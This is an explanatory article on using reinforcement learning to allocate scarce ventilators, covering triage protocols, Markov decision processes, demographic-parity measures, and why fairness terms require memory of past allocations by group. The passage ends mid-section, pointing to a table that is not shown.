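# Counting past allocations by group: equity terms in reinforcement learning for scarce medical resources

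## What does a system that allocates scarce ventilators have to decide?

Triage means sorting patients when there is too little treatment for all of them. In intensive care, the scarce item is often the mechanical ventilator, a machine that pushes air into the lungs of someone who cannot breathe well enough alone. Hospitals mostly plan to have a committee triage patients using a written protocol. Researchers have also tried to compute a triage rule with reinforcement learning. They describe the hospital to a program, reward the program for each patient who survives, and let it learn by trial and error in a simulator which patients to ventilate. A rule designed only to save lives may give ventilators to patients in some demographic groups less often than in others. One remedy is to give the program counts of how many patients in each group have needed a ventilator so far and how many got one.

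### A shortage, day by day

In March 2020, hospitals in northern Italy had more patients in respiratory failure than they could treat, and doctors chose whom to treat by age and health. New York City expected to run out of ventilators within weeks. Han and Koch (2020), in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*, explain that a stockpile would not have solved the problem because each machine needs trained staff, models differ between hospitals, and hospitals lease most of their ventilators, since owning them is unprofitable.

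*Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York hospital system that owned 263 ventilators before the pandemic and put 2,365 patients on one between March and June 2020. The researchers assumed that rationing should begin when 250 machines were in use, and actual use peaked at about 350. Because the system found enough extra machines for every patient in the records, each patient's outcome is known, and a simulation can replay the spring with fewer machines and count who would have died.

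A system that allocates scarce ventilators has to decide repeatedly who gets one, because new patients keep arriving and ventilators keep coming free. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2023) used data on 11,773 intensive-care admissions, in which about 12 new patients a day needed a ventilator and kept it for 4.8 days on average. At that rate, roughly 58 ventilators are in use on an ordinary day. A hospital with only 40 would have about eight come free each day for 12 new patients. The system has to choose which eight patients get one, and its choices affect how many ventilators are free the next day.

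### The protocols that people wrote

Someone other than the patient's own doctor usually decides who gets a ventilator. Under the guidelines of the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law (2015), the treating doctor sends clinical data to a triage officer or committee that never meets the patient. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Critical Care in Public Health Emergency* (2021) assigns this decision to a triage team, partly to spare clinicians the distress of making it.

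The simplest rule available to such a committee is a lottery. Its defenders argue that it treats every life as equal and gives every patient the same chance. The New York Task Force rejected it as the main rule because it does nothing to save more lives. The Task Force also rejected first come, first served, which Walsh and colleagues say favours people who can get to a hospital quickly. Another simple rule is to treat the youngest first. Younger patients survive more often and have more years ahead of them, but the Task Force rejected advanced age as a criterion because it considered this discrimination against the elderly.

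Most American state guidelines recommend a severity score instead. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 26 state guidelines and found that 24 recommended a scoring system and 15 used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. SOFA gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, heart and circulation, brain, and kidneys), for a total of 0 to 24, with higher totals for sicker patients.

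A European working group drafted SOFA in 1994, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. Its purpose was to describe organ failure, not to predict death or guide triage. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) stress in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that it was not meant to predict death, but it does so fairly well. Given a random patient who died and a random survivor, the original score ranks the one who died as sicker about 77% of the time, and the 2025 revision does so about 79% of the time, according to figures in *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*. The protocols described here all use the original score.

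New York's protocol, labeled "SOFA" in the later comparisons, sorts patients into three bands. A score of 7 or less gives high priority, 8 to 11 intermediate, and above 11 low. The sickest patients come last because they are the least likely to survive even with a ventilator. A lottery breaks ties.

The multiprinciple protocol, modelled on Maryland's, adds longer-term prospects. A patient gets 1 to 4 points for SOFA and 3 more for a severe comorbidity, meaning another illness likely to kill within about a year. Patients with fewer points get higher priority. The two protocols can rank the same patients in opposite orders. In New York, a patient with a SOFA score of 6 and an advanced cancer has high priority, and one with a score of 13 and no other illness has low priority. Under the multiprinciple protocol, the cancer patient has 4 points and the other has 3, so the patient without cancer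 goes first.

Two groups of researchers simulated these rules with one ventilator for every two patients. *Simulation of Ventilator Allocation in Critically Ill Patients with COVID-19* (Bhavani, Luo and colleagues, 2021) used data on 998 COVID patients from the Chicago area, 62% of whom survived when all had a ventilator. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) used data on 3,707 admissions of all kinds from Rochester, New York, and 73% of those patients survived.

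| Protocol | Who comes first | Ties | Survival, Chicago | Survival, Rochester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Chance alone | None | 31.1% | 36.3% |
| Youngest first | The younger patient (Rochester: ten-year age bands) | Lottery | 34.7% | 39.2% |
| SOFA | Score 0–7, then 8–11, then above 11 | Lottery | 32.9% | 37.6% |
| Multiprinciple | Fewest points: SOFA 0–8 = 1, 9–11 = 2, 12–14 = 3, above 14 = 4; severe comorbidity adds 3 | Age group (0–49, 50–69, 70–84, 85 and over), then lottery; Rochester: lottery only | 33.5% | 37.1% |

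The gains over a lottery are small. One reason is that 86% of patients in the Rochester data scored 7 or less when they went on the ventilator. With so many patients in the top priority band, about three in four random pairs tie, and New York's protocol then chooses between them by lottery.

### What a fixed score leaves out

Except for the lottery, each of these rules ranks a patient using only facts about that patient. The supply of ventilators determines only where the cut-off falls. In New York, for example, intermediate patients get whatever machines remain after the high-priority patients have theirs. Li and colleagues object that such a static score cannot take into account how severe the shortage is or who else needs the machine.

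Suppose one ventilator is free and two patients need it. The first has a 70% chance of surviving with it and would need it for twelve days. The second has a 60% chance and would need it for three. If no other patients are coming, the first patient is the better choice, with 0.7 expected survivors against 0.6. But if patients like the second keep arriving, the ventilator can treat four of them in twelve days, for 2.4 expected survivors against 0.7. The better choice depends on who else will need the ventilator, so a score based only on the patient can't identify it in both cases. The Chicago and Rochester simulations could not have shown this, because both allocated each patient once and did not account for how long anyone used a ventilator.

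In New York the omission is partly deliberate. Han and Koch report that triage officers may not compare patients with one another, because comparison could amplify biases already present in health care. The ranking can still change, since New York reassesses ventilated patients after 48 hours, after 120, and every 48 hours after that. A patient who fails to improve can lose the ventilator to someone with better prospects. But each reassessment depends on the patient's own course, not on how many people are waiting.

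### One morning as a Markov decision process

Computing a rule that takes the queue into account requires a model of how each choice affects later ones, and the standard model is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément, Chan and colleagues (2021) used it in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* to derive short decision trees that a committee could follow under stress. They concluded that New York's official guidelines needed adapting to COVID.

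A hospital has 40 ventilators, 33 of them in use, and twelve new patients need one. The **state**, written *s*, is all the information the decision-maker has: each patient's condition (organ scores, vital signs, age, other illnesses) and which patients are already on a ventilator.

The **action**, *a*, is the day's allocation. If patients already on ventilators must keep them, the hospital has to choose seven of the twelve newcomers, which it can do in 792 ways.

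The **transition** is what changes by the next morning, largely by chance. Ventilated patients improve, get worse, recover or die, and new ones arrive. Simulations generally assume that a patient who needs a ventilator and does not get one dies. Some of these patients would survive, so Bhavani and colleagues reran their simulation with 10% of them surviving and found much the same results.

The **reward** is a number calculated for each day, for example by adding 1 for each patient who leaves the hospital alive and subtracting 1 for each who dies. Whoever writes the reward decides what the system is trained to achieve, so if the reward counts only survivors and deaths, the system is not trained to achieve anything else.

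A **policy** is a rule that gives an action for every state. The written protocols are policies too. They just use very little of the state: a lottery needs only the list of who is waiting, and New York's rule needs little more than a SOFA score for each patient. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time, where time usually enters with a discount. A factor γ (gamma) slightly below 1 shrinks each later day's reward, so that the total to maximise is

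R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is today's reward, R₁ tomorrow's, and so on. With γ = 0.99, a survivor ten days from now counts for about 0.90 of a survivor today.

Many learning systems do not search for the policy directly. They estimate **Q-values**. Q(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well from then on. It satisfies

Q(*s*, *a*) = expected value of [ R + γ · max Q(*s*′, *a*′) ]

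where R is the reward for the day, *s*′ is the next morning's state and the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available then. In words, the worth of a choice is what it earns today plus the discounted worth of the position it leaves behind. Once the Q-values are good, the policy is easy: take the action with the highest one.

Giving the ventilator to the twelve-day patient or to the three-day patient earns the same reward that day, because either way one patient dies without a ventilator and the other is still being treated. The Q-values differ because only choosing the three-day patient frees the ventilator by the end of the week.

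All of this assumes the **Markov property**, which means that once the present state *s* and action *a* are known, knowing the past as well would not improve the forecast of what comes next. Formally, the next state and reward have the same probability given *s* and *a* as they do given *s*, *a* and the entire history before them.

Whether the Markov property holds depends on how the state describes the hospital. Suppose the state contains each patient's SOFA score for today and nothing else about their health. Two patients both score 9, but yesterday one scored 12 and the other scored 6. The first is probably recovering and the second is probably getting worse, but their entries in the state are identical, so the property does not hold. Adding yesterday's score to the state would fix this particular problem.

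### Measuring whether groups fare alike

None of the quantities so far refers to a patient's demographic group, but rules that never mention race can produce unequal results, as Bhavani and colleagues found for Black patients under SOFA-based protocols. Detecting this requires a measure of how results differ between groups.

The usual starting point is the **allocation rate**, which is *m*/*n* for a group in which *n* patients needed a ventilator and *m* of them received one. **Demographic parity** means that this rate is the same for every group. The **demographic parity ratio** (DPR) measures how close a set of allocations comes to parity by dividing the lowest group rate by the highest.

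If two groups make 50 requests each and the hospital meets 40 from one and 30 from the other, the rates are 80% and 60%. The DPR is 60/80, or 75%. Equal rates would give a DPR of 100%.

The ratio is convenient, but it doesn't show the absolute rates. Rates of 20% and 15% also give a DPR of 75%, but the gap is 5 percentage points instead of 20, and most patients in both groups go without a ventilator. With four groups, the ratio reflects only the highest and lowest rates, not the two in between. It is also unstable when a group is small. Li and colleagues' data contain 479 Asian patients and 7,509 White patients, so a few decisions shift the Asian rate far more than the White rate. Because of chance, even a fair lottery will rarely produce a DPR of exactly 100%.

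The DPR is calculated after the ventilators have been allocated. The proposal is to use the same information to make decisions while patients are still arriving. The state would include a running tally for each group, with *n* for the patients who have needed a ventilator so far and *m* for those who received one, and the reward would fall as the groups' rates drew apart. Suppose 40 of 50 patients in one group have received ventilators (80%) and 30 of 50 in the other (60%). If two new patients, one from each group, had nearly equal prospects and needed the same machine, the policy would earn more reward by giving it to the patient from the group at 60%.

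## Why must the policy remember how earlier patients were treated?

If a hospital treats the groups evenly each day without keeping a tally of past allocations, the results even out, but slowly. A ventilator shortage may last only a few weeks, so it could end before that happens.

### A coin toss every morning

Suppose that each morning one ventilator comes free and two patients with equal chances of survival need it, one from group A and one from group B. The hospital tosses a coin to choose between them.

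Let *D* be the number of ventilators group A has received so far minus the number group B has received. Each toss moves *D* up or down by 1. Averaged over many imagined repetitions of the same period, *D* is zero, but in any one repetition it drifts. After *T* days its standard deviation is √*T*. The distribution is close to a bell curve, for which the average distance from zero is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. So the average gap between the groups is about

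√(2*T*/π)

After 100 days, a typical gap between the groups is 8 ventilators, with 54 going to one group and 46 to the other, a DPR of 85%. In nearly 6% of repetitions, the split is 60 to 40 or more uneven.

A policy that uses the counts can give the ventilator to whichever group has received fewer, and toss a coin only when the counts are equal. The gap between the counts is then 1 after an odd number of days and 0 after an even number. This does not lower the expected number of survivors, because the two patients are equally likely to survive.

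| Days (one ventilator each) | Average gap, coin toss | Gap in allocation rates, coin toss | Largest gap, using counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 ventilators | 25 percentage points | 1 ventilator |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.8 | 1 |

Under the coin toss, the gap between groups in the number of ventilators received keeps growing, while the gap in allocation rates shrinks. If parity means equal rates, enough coin tosses will nearly achieve it without any memory, so counting past allocations matters most over short periods.

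They also matter more for small groups. If a coin toss decided each patient's access, the standard deviation of the allocation rate would be about 0.6 percentage points for the 7,509 White patients in Li and colleagues' data and 2.3 for the 479 Asian patients. In a single wave with 20 Asian patients, it would be 11 points.

All this assumes a fair coin. If a rule favours group A by 60 to 40 every day, the groups' rates settle 20 points apart, and the gap does not shrink with time. Counting past allocations would let the policy correct this too, although a fixed change to the daily rule might be enough.

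Even if the reward penalises the gap, an ordinary reinforcement-learning program cannot find the better policy by itself when the counts are missing from the state. Suppose it is the last morning and the reward is minus the final gap. If group A is three ventilators ahead, choosing B's patient leaves a gap of 2 and choosing A's leaves a gap of 4. If group B is three ahead, the results are reversed. In both cases, the state is one free ventilator and two equally sick patients. After training on equal numbers of both kinds of morning, the program has a Q-value of −3 for either choice, so the Q-values give no basis for choosing. The Markov property fails because the reward depends on the counts, which the state leaves out.

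In this toy case, a hospital could also alternate by the calendar, choosing group A on odd days and group B on even days. That works only because the same choice comes up every morning. Once there are days when only one group has a patient waiting, the hospital can no longer tell from the date which group is behind.

### Fairness as a property of a history

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) give a general account of this problem in *Remembering to Be Fair*. They call fairness non-Markovian, meaning that judging it requires the history of states and actions, not just the latest state. Their opening example is a program that ships 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries over four months. One plan sends country A 20,000 doses a month for two months, then does the same for country B. The other sends each country 10,000 doses every month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses in total,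 but under the first plan country B has no vaccine for two months while people there fall ill.

If one ventilator were contested each day, a hospital could give it to group A for 50 days and to group B for the next 50. The final counts would be equal, but on day 50 group A would have received 50 more ventilators than group B, and the later allocations would do nothing for the patients from group B who had already died.

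So a definition of fairness over time has to specify when to check. Alamdari and colleagues start with a status function, which turns a history into one number for each person or group, such as the ventilators received so far. An aggregation function then turns those numbers into a single fairness score. They distinguish four schedules for applying it:

| Kind of fairness | When to calculate the score | Ventilator example |
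|---|---|---|
| Long-term | Once, at the end | On day 100 |
| Periodic | At fixed intervals | Every week |
| Anytime | At every step | Every day |
| Bounded | Whenever a chosen condition holds | After every 50 ventilators allocated |

Any schedule except the long-term one produces several scores, which can be combined by adding them, averaging them, or keeping only the worst. All three methods lose information, because each date's score measures the size of the gap between groups but not which group was behind. Suppose group A is 4 ventilators ahead throughout March and group B is 4 ahead throughout April. These scores would record two unfair months, although someone might argue that the months cancel out.

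Alamdari and colleagues allow for the second view by also defining a running measure for each group, which is its status minus the average status, added up over time. Under the lopsided vaccine plan, country B is below the average by 10,000 doses after the first month, 20,000 after the second, 10,000 after the third and zero after the fourth, so its total is −40,000. Deliveries are equal by the end, but the total would return to zero only if country B were then ahead of the average for a while.

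Making group A wait for ventilators in April because group B waited in March equalises the groups' experience over time. But the April patients are different people from the March patients, so it isn't obvious that anyone should want this.

### How much of the past the state has to hold

Adding the number of ventilators each group has received to the state restores the Markov property, because the gap depends only on those totals. In the coin-toss example, there are just 101 possible pairs of totals after 100 days. Putting the entire history in the state would also work in principle, but it is impractical because even this simple example has 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 10³⁰, and a learning program would almost never encounter the same one twice.

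**Memory augmentation** means adding such a summary to the state. Alamdari and colleagues define it by a finite set of memory values, a starting value, and an update rule that computes the next value from the current one, the action taken and the new state. For ventilators, the memory would be the running tally of *n* and *m* for each group, which starts at zero and goes up with each request and each allocation. Adding this memory doesn't change how patients get sick or recover.

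Two theorems in the same work establish which histories a finite memory can summarise. A finite memory is enough if the status function takes only finitely many values and, for each value, a finite automaton can recognise the histories that produce it. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal settings that reads the history one step at a time. To prove this, Alamdari and colleagues run one automaton for each possible value and use their combined settings as the memory. At any moment, exactly one automaton accepts the history so far, which identifies the current value.

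The other theorem is the converse. If some finite memory is enough, the state and the memory together form a suitable automaton, so the status function must meet both conditions.

A fixed amount of memory is enough to track which group received the last ventilator, since the policy only has to store one letter. It is not enough to track the total number of ventilators each group has received, because those totals can grow without limit. It is also not enough to track which group has received more so far, even though there are only three possible values (A, B or neither). To know whether group B has caught up, the policy must store the size of group A's lead, which can also grow without limit.

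A finite memory therefore cannot handle the cumulative counts in general. This hardly matters for a hospital that runs the system for 100 days, since the counts cannot exceed the number of patients who arrive. Alamdari and colleagues make the same point about running totals. Over long periods, however, the growing memory becomes a problem for learning, which *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) tries to solve.

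What the policy must remember also depends on when fairness is checked. If the checks are weekly, the state must include the day of the week, because an action just before a check may be worth more than the same action just after one. The fairness scores also have to be summed, as rewards are, with or without a discount. If only the worst day's score mattered, the state would also need to include the worst score so far.

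### Training on counts that never occurred

Adding counts makes the state correct but gives the program more states to learn about. A program that has learned what to do when the groups have received 30 and 40 ventilators may still have to learn what to do when they have received 31 and 38.

Alamdari and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories (FairQCM). In ordinary Q-learning, each step of experience updates one Q-value, using the state the program was in, the action it took, the reward it received and the state it reached. FairQCM reuses the step with different counts. Suppose the real counts were 40 and 30 and the ventilator went to a patient from group B. The program keeps the patients, the action and the next morning's patients, but replaces the counts with, say, 35 and 35. It then works out what the counts after the allocation and the fairness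 reward would have been, and makes another update.

This is legitimate because the counts do not affect what happens to the patients. It would not be legitimate if, for example, people stopped coming to the hospital because their group had often been refused. The program must also choose the substitute counts before it observes the outcome of the action. If it made extra copies only after someone won a lottery, winning would look more common than it is. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, with this precaution and the usual conditions on how fast the program learns, a version with a separate table entry for each state converges to the correct Q-values.

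They tested a neural-network version in two small simulations. In the first, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps, and a server chooses which of five customers gets it. Each customer is at the counter 80% of the time, and if the server picks someone who is absent, the doughnut is wasted. The reward at each step is the sum, over customers, of the logarithm of one plus the number of doughnuts received so far, so a doughnut adds more to the reward when it goes to someone who has had few.

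FairQCM scored higher than the other learning methods over ten runs. One of those methods stored the same counts but did not replay experiences with altered counts, so FairQCM's advantage came from its training rather than the information it stored. FairQCM also used larger batches of stored experience for each update, which may account for part of the advantage. Another method had no explicit counts and used a recurrent neural network, which learns its own summary of the past. It beat some of the methods with hand-designed memories and learned sooner not to waste doughnuts.

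The second simulation is closer to ventilator allocation because it concerns groups. A bank can lend to two borrowers in group A, who each start with a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and two in group B, who each start with a 90% chance. Each repayment raises the borrower's chance by 10 percentage points and each default lowers it by 10, within limits. The bank grants one loan at each of 40 steps. Its reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the two groups' total loans, with a large penalty if its profit margin ends below 10%.

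One method stored both group totals. FairQCM stored only how far the leading group was ahead, which is all this reward depends on. Every method met the profit target, and FairQCM again had the best fairness score.

The lending reward compares numbers of loans, not allocation rates. The difference matters little when both groups have two members who apply equally often. But in a hospital where one group makes ten times as many requests as another, giving both groups the same number of ventilators would produce very unequal rates, so the memory must include the number of requests (*n*) as well as the number of allocations (*m*).

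Neither simulation included a learning program without memory, so the results compare ways of remembering but do not measure how much remembering helps.

### What a policy without memory can miss

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) make that comparison in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, with both a proof and an experiment. They score outcomes by Nash social welfare, the geometric mean of what each person receives. For two people, this is the square root of the product of the two amounts, so it is high when both do well and zero if either gets nothing.

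Their proof uses a process with *n* people and three steps. First, the process selects one person at random, each with probability 1/*n*. Next, that person receives 1 unit. At the third step, the situation looks the same whoever was selected, and the policy must give 1 unit to everyone except one person it chooses.

A policy with memory leaves out the person who has already been served, so everyone ends with 1 unit and the welfare is 1. A policy without memory cannot identify that person. It leaves out the right person with probability 1/*n*, whether it always leaves out the same one or picks at random. Otherwise, somebody ends with nothing and the welfare is zero. Its expected welfare is therefore 1/*n*, which is one half with two people and one tenth with ten.

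The loss in this example is large partly because Nash welfare is a geometric mean. After a wrong guess, one person has 2 units, one has none and the other *n* − 2 have 1 each. Nash welfare is then zero, the same as if nobody had received anything, although with ten people many would call the inequality modest. A measure that penalizes such inequality less would still show a loss from forgetting, but a smaller one.

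In the experiment, a simulated taxi served passengers on several routes, with the goal of high Nash welfare across them. Fan and colleagues' method, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a running total of the reward from each route. For each possible action, it adds the estimated future rewards to these totals, then picks the action whose sums give the highest welfare. When Fan and colleagues used the same learned estimates but ignored the running totals, the taxi did worse on both Nash welfare and average reward. A taxi with memory can serve one route for a while and then switch, whereas one without memory has to drive a single large loop to serve everyone.

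Fixed weights cannot replace a memory of past allocations. Peng, Tian and Fain (2023), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give the example of a taxi that has time for three rides in neighbourhood A, two in B, or one in each. If a ride in A is worth *w* and a ride in B is worth 1 − *w*, one ride in each is worth 1. This balanced plan beats three rides in A only if *w* is below one third, and beats two rides in B only if *w* is above one half. No weight meets both conditions. Similarly, a permanent bonus for patients in a disadvantaged group may reverse the imbalance, whereas a policy that counts past allocations can stop favouring the group once it has caught up.

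But finding the best policy with memory can be very hard. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, which means there is some fixed margin of error that no efficient algorithm can guarantee to stay within, unless P equals NP. They start from the problem of dividing indivisible items among people who value them differently, which is already known to be APX-hard. They turn it into a decision process in which the items come up one at a time and each action awards the current item to somebody. A good policy gives a good division of the items, so an efficient way to find one would solve the original problem too.

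That proof lets the number of people grow without limit. But Peng and colleagues give an algorithm for the case where the number is fixed and small changes in the totals cause only small changes in welfare. It finds a nearly optimal policy using the state, the time and the rewards accumulated so far, and its running time is polynomial in the number of states. A hospital that tracks four demographic groups is closer to this case, although its patients' conditions alone produce an enormous number of states.

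### Equal in each run or equal on average

The argument for memory depends on what we choose to equalise. **Realised parity** is equality in what happened in one run, while **expected parity** is equality on average over many runs. The daily coin toss has perfect expected parity, but its realised gap after 100 days averages 8 ventilators.

A more extreme policy shows how far expected parity can be from the actual allocation. On the first morning, the hospital tosses a coin, and the winning group gets every contested ventilator for the rest of the year. Each group's expected allocation rate is 50%, so expected parity is perfect, even though in every run one group gets none of the contested ventilators.

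Fan and colleagues object to expected parity for this reason. They compare a random policy, which gives two people (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, with a steady policy, which always gives both slightly less than 0.5. Averaging the rewards first gives each person 0.5 under the random policy, for a Nash welfare of 0.5, slightly above the steady policy's. Calculating the welfare of each run first gives the random policy zero every time and the steady policy just under 0.5.

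The general rule is Jensen's inequality. For a concave welfare function *W*, which favours equal outcomes over unequal ones with the same total, and a vector *G* of what each group receives,

E[*W*(*G*)] ≤ *W*(E[*G*])

where E means the average over runs. The left side is expected welfare, which rewards equality within each run. The right side is the welfare of the expected outcome, which can be high even when every single run is unequal. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, use the standard names, expected scalarised return for the left side and scalarised expected return for the right. In their own small example, which scores a result by multiplying two rewards, an even mix of two lopsided actions scores 25 if one averages first and 9 if one scores each run first. A balanced action scores 16 both ways. So each target selects a different policy.

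The case for memory is much weaker when the target is set on expected totals. In Fan and colleagues' three-step process, a memoryless policy that leaves someone out at random gives every person an expected total of 1, just as the policy with memory does. Methods that constrain expected rates can therefore work without counting past allocations.

A pandemic wave happens once in each hospital, so a group that received few ventilators there gets no benefit from other possible runs in which it would have received more. The expected target still has some merit, because a lottery is fair in the same sense. And if a hundred hospitals used the same policy independently, their chance imbalances would largely cancel across the country.

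Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) disagree with Fan and colleagues. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, they argue that the right target is the welfare of expected returns, because the welfare function is nonlinear and expected welfare therefore cannot guarantee fairness. But nonlinearity only explains why the two targets differ, and is not a reason to prefer either one.

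Their method also fails to optimise the target they defend. It adds the accumulated rewards to the state, which is memory augmentation again, and pays the program at each step for the change in welfare:

*W*(total after the step) − *W*(total before the step)

Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the welfare of the final totals minus the welfare at the start. The program maximises the average of this over runs, which is expected welfare, the target Siddique and colleagues rejected. They state that the two problems are equivalent, but Jensen's inequality shows that in general they are not. Kim and colleagues use the same construction and prove that it yields expected welfare.

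A small calculation confirms this. Siddique and colleagues measure welfare as a weighted sum that gives the worst-off the largest weight. With weights of 2/3 for the worse-off of two groups and 1/3 for the better-off, we can compare a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) with a policy that always gives (0.45, 0.45).

| Policy | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.33 |
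| Always (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The coin toss is better by the stated target, but the program would learn the steady policy. The target and what the program learns match only in special cases, such as when every run ends with the same totals.

No reward given at each step could fix this in the same way. As Kim and colleagues explain, under the welfare of expected returns, the value of an action depends on the policy's average results across all its runs, which a single run does not show. Their method for that objective uses how often a policy visits each state and takes each action.

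Siddique and colleagues also mix the two targets in their experiments. They train with the step-by-step reward but calculate welfare scores by averaging the returns over 100 runs and then applying the welfare function. A policy that favoured one objective in half the runs and another in the rest would score well, even though no single run was balanced.

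## How are the counts and the equity penalty built into the learning system?

Li and colleagues built a system that allocates ventilators once a day using both the group counts and the equity penalty. They first described it in 2023 and published a revised version at the IJCAI conference in 2025. Doctors have already prescribed a ventilator for every patient the system considers, so it determines only which of those patients receive one.

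### What the state contains

The model hospital has *N* beds. For each bed, the state holds a list of 38 features describing the patient, *x*ᵢ, and a marker, *I*ᵢ, which is 1 if the patient is already on a ventilator and 0 otherwise. The features include the six SOFA organ scores, vital signs, other illnesses, age, sex, and race or ethnicity, all scaled between 0 and 1. Three codes replace the features when there is no current patient: all ones if the patient has just recovered, all minus ones if the patient has just died, and all zeros if the bed is empty.

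The equity version adds eight numbers to the state, *n* and *m* for each of four groups (Black, White, Asian and Hispanic patients). With 40 ventilators, the network allows for 64 beds, so the state has about 2,500 numbers. Only the eight added numbers hold any information about earlier patients.

A designer could instead store *m* and the untreated count, *n* − *m*, which carry the same information. If 20 Black patients have needed a ventilator and 10 received one, then 10 went without, and any two of these numbers give the third. Storing only the allocation rate would lose the size of the counts. A rate of 50% could mean 10 out of 20 or 1,000 out of 2,000, and one more ventilator raises the first to 55% but barely changes the second.

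The four groups include 10,998 of the 11,773 patients in the data, leaving out 775, or about one in fifteen. The equity penalty has no count for these patients, so it stays the same whether or not they get ventilators.

### What the system can do, and what happens next

An action assigns each bed a 1 (ventilate) or a 0 (do not ventilate). The number of ones cannot exceed the number of ventilators, *C*, and a patient already on a ventilator keeps it until recovery or death. Li and colleagues call the second constraint optional because protocols differ on withdrawing ventilators. New York's protocol allows it, while Maryland's has no mechanism for it.

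The ban on withdrawing ventilators limits how fast the system can correct an imbalance, since it can only do so through new patients. On a morning when no ventilator is free, the system has nothing to allocate, but the equity penalty still applies.

A patient who is refused a ventilator dies by the next day. A ventilated patient moves to a new condition, with probabilities that depend only on that patient's present condition. New patients arrive in empty beds. Their number follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 12, so between 5 and 19 arrive on most days. Each patient adds to *n* only once, because refused patients die before they can ask again.

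### Survivors, ventilator days and equity

The reward has three parts. The first adds 1 for each patient who leaves alive and subtracts 1 for each who dies, with or without a ventilator. One patient surviving instead of dying is therefore worth 2 points.

The second part subtracts 0.1 points a day for each ventilator in use. This discourages long stays and corrects a side effect of discounting. Li and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, so postponing a death by one day makes its penalty 5% smaller. Without the deduction, the system would gain up to 0.05 points a day by ventilating someone who was certain to die, even if another patient could have used the machine.

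Neither part uses race, but together they can affect groups differently. Ventilation lasted an average of 4.3 days for White patients, 5.9 for Black patients and 6.5 for Hispanic patients. The average charge is therefore 0.43 points for a White patient and 0.65 for a Hispanic patient, and the White patient's ventilator becomes available about two days sooner on average.

The third part is the equity penalty. It uses the KL divergence between two sets of proportions, each group's share of the requests and its share of the ventilators. If *p*ₖ is the first share for group *k* and *q*ₖ is the second,

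KL = Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ)

where the sum runs over the four groups and ln is the natural logarithm.

To see how this relates to demographic parity, let *r*ₖ be a group's allocation rate and *r* the rate for all patients together. Dividing a group's share of requests by its share of ventilators gives *r*/*r*ₖ, so the formula becomes

KL = ln *r* − Σ *p*ₖ ln *r*ₖ

The overall rate *r* is the average of the group rates, weighted by *p*ₖ. The KL divergence is therefore the logarithm of the average rate minus the weighted average of the logarithms of the group rates. By Jensen's inequality, this difference is zero when all groups have the same allocation rate and positive otherwise.

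The divergence does not depend on how many patients the hospital treats overall. For example, halving every group's rate subtracts the same amount from both terms, so the divergence stays the same.

As printed, the reward is

*R* = *R*ₜ + *μR*ᵥ + *λR*_f

where *R*ₜ is survivors minus deaths, *R*ᵥ is the number of ventilators in use and *R*_f is the KL divergence. The settings are *μ* = −0.1 and *λ* = 1,000. Taken literally, this formula would pay the system for treating groups unequally, because it adds a positive multiple of the divergence. A minus sign is clearly meant, since the paper calls the term a penalty and fairness improved when Li and colleagues raised *λ*. The intended reward for a day is

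survivors − deaths − 0.1 × ventilators in use − 1,000 × KL

### What one ventilator is worth

Suppose that after about a week 100 patients have needed a ventilator and 70 have received one. One machine is free, and a Black patient and a White patient are waiting for it. The requests below already include both patients.

| Group | Requests (*n*) | Ventilated (*m*) | Untreated (*n* − *m*) | Allocation rate | Share of requests | Share of ventilators |
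|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75% | 60% | 64.3% |
| Black | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 20% | 14.3% |
| Hispanic | 15 | 11 | 4 | 73% | 15% | 15.7% |
| Asian | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 5% | 5.7% |

The four terms of the sum are −0.0414 for White patients, +0.0673 for Black patients, −0.0070 for Hispanic patients and −0.0067 for Asian patients. They add up to a KL divergence of about 0.0122. With *λ* = 1,000, the day's penalty is 12.2 points, about the same as the points lost when six patients die instead of surviving.

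The divergence falls to 0.0074 if the free ventilator goes to the Black patient and rises to 0.0132 if it goes to the White patient. That difference is worth 5.9 points of reward, compared with 2 for a life. So the reward would be higher for giving the ventilator to the Black patient, even if the White patient were certain to survive with it and the Black patient were certain to die.

The preference is this strong because the counts are small. One more ventilator for a group lowers the divergence by about

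1 / (total requests × the group's allocation rate)

apart from a term that is the same for every group. A ventilator therefore counts for more when it goes to a group with a low rate, and for less as requests accumulate. With all the counts in the table a hundred times larger, every rate would be the same and so would the divergence, but the choice between the two patients would change the day's penalty by only 0.07 points.

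That is the effect on a single day. Because the counts are cumulative, today's choice also changes the penalty on every later day. The last column of the table below sums these effects with a discount factor of 0.95, assuming 12 new requests a day and no other change in the groups' rates.

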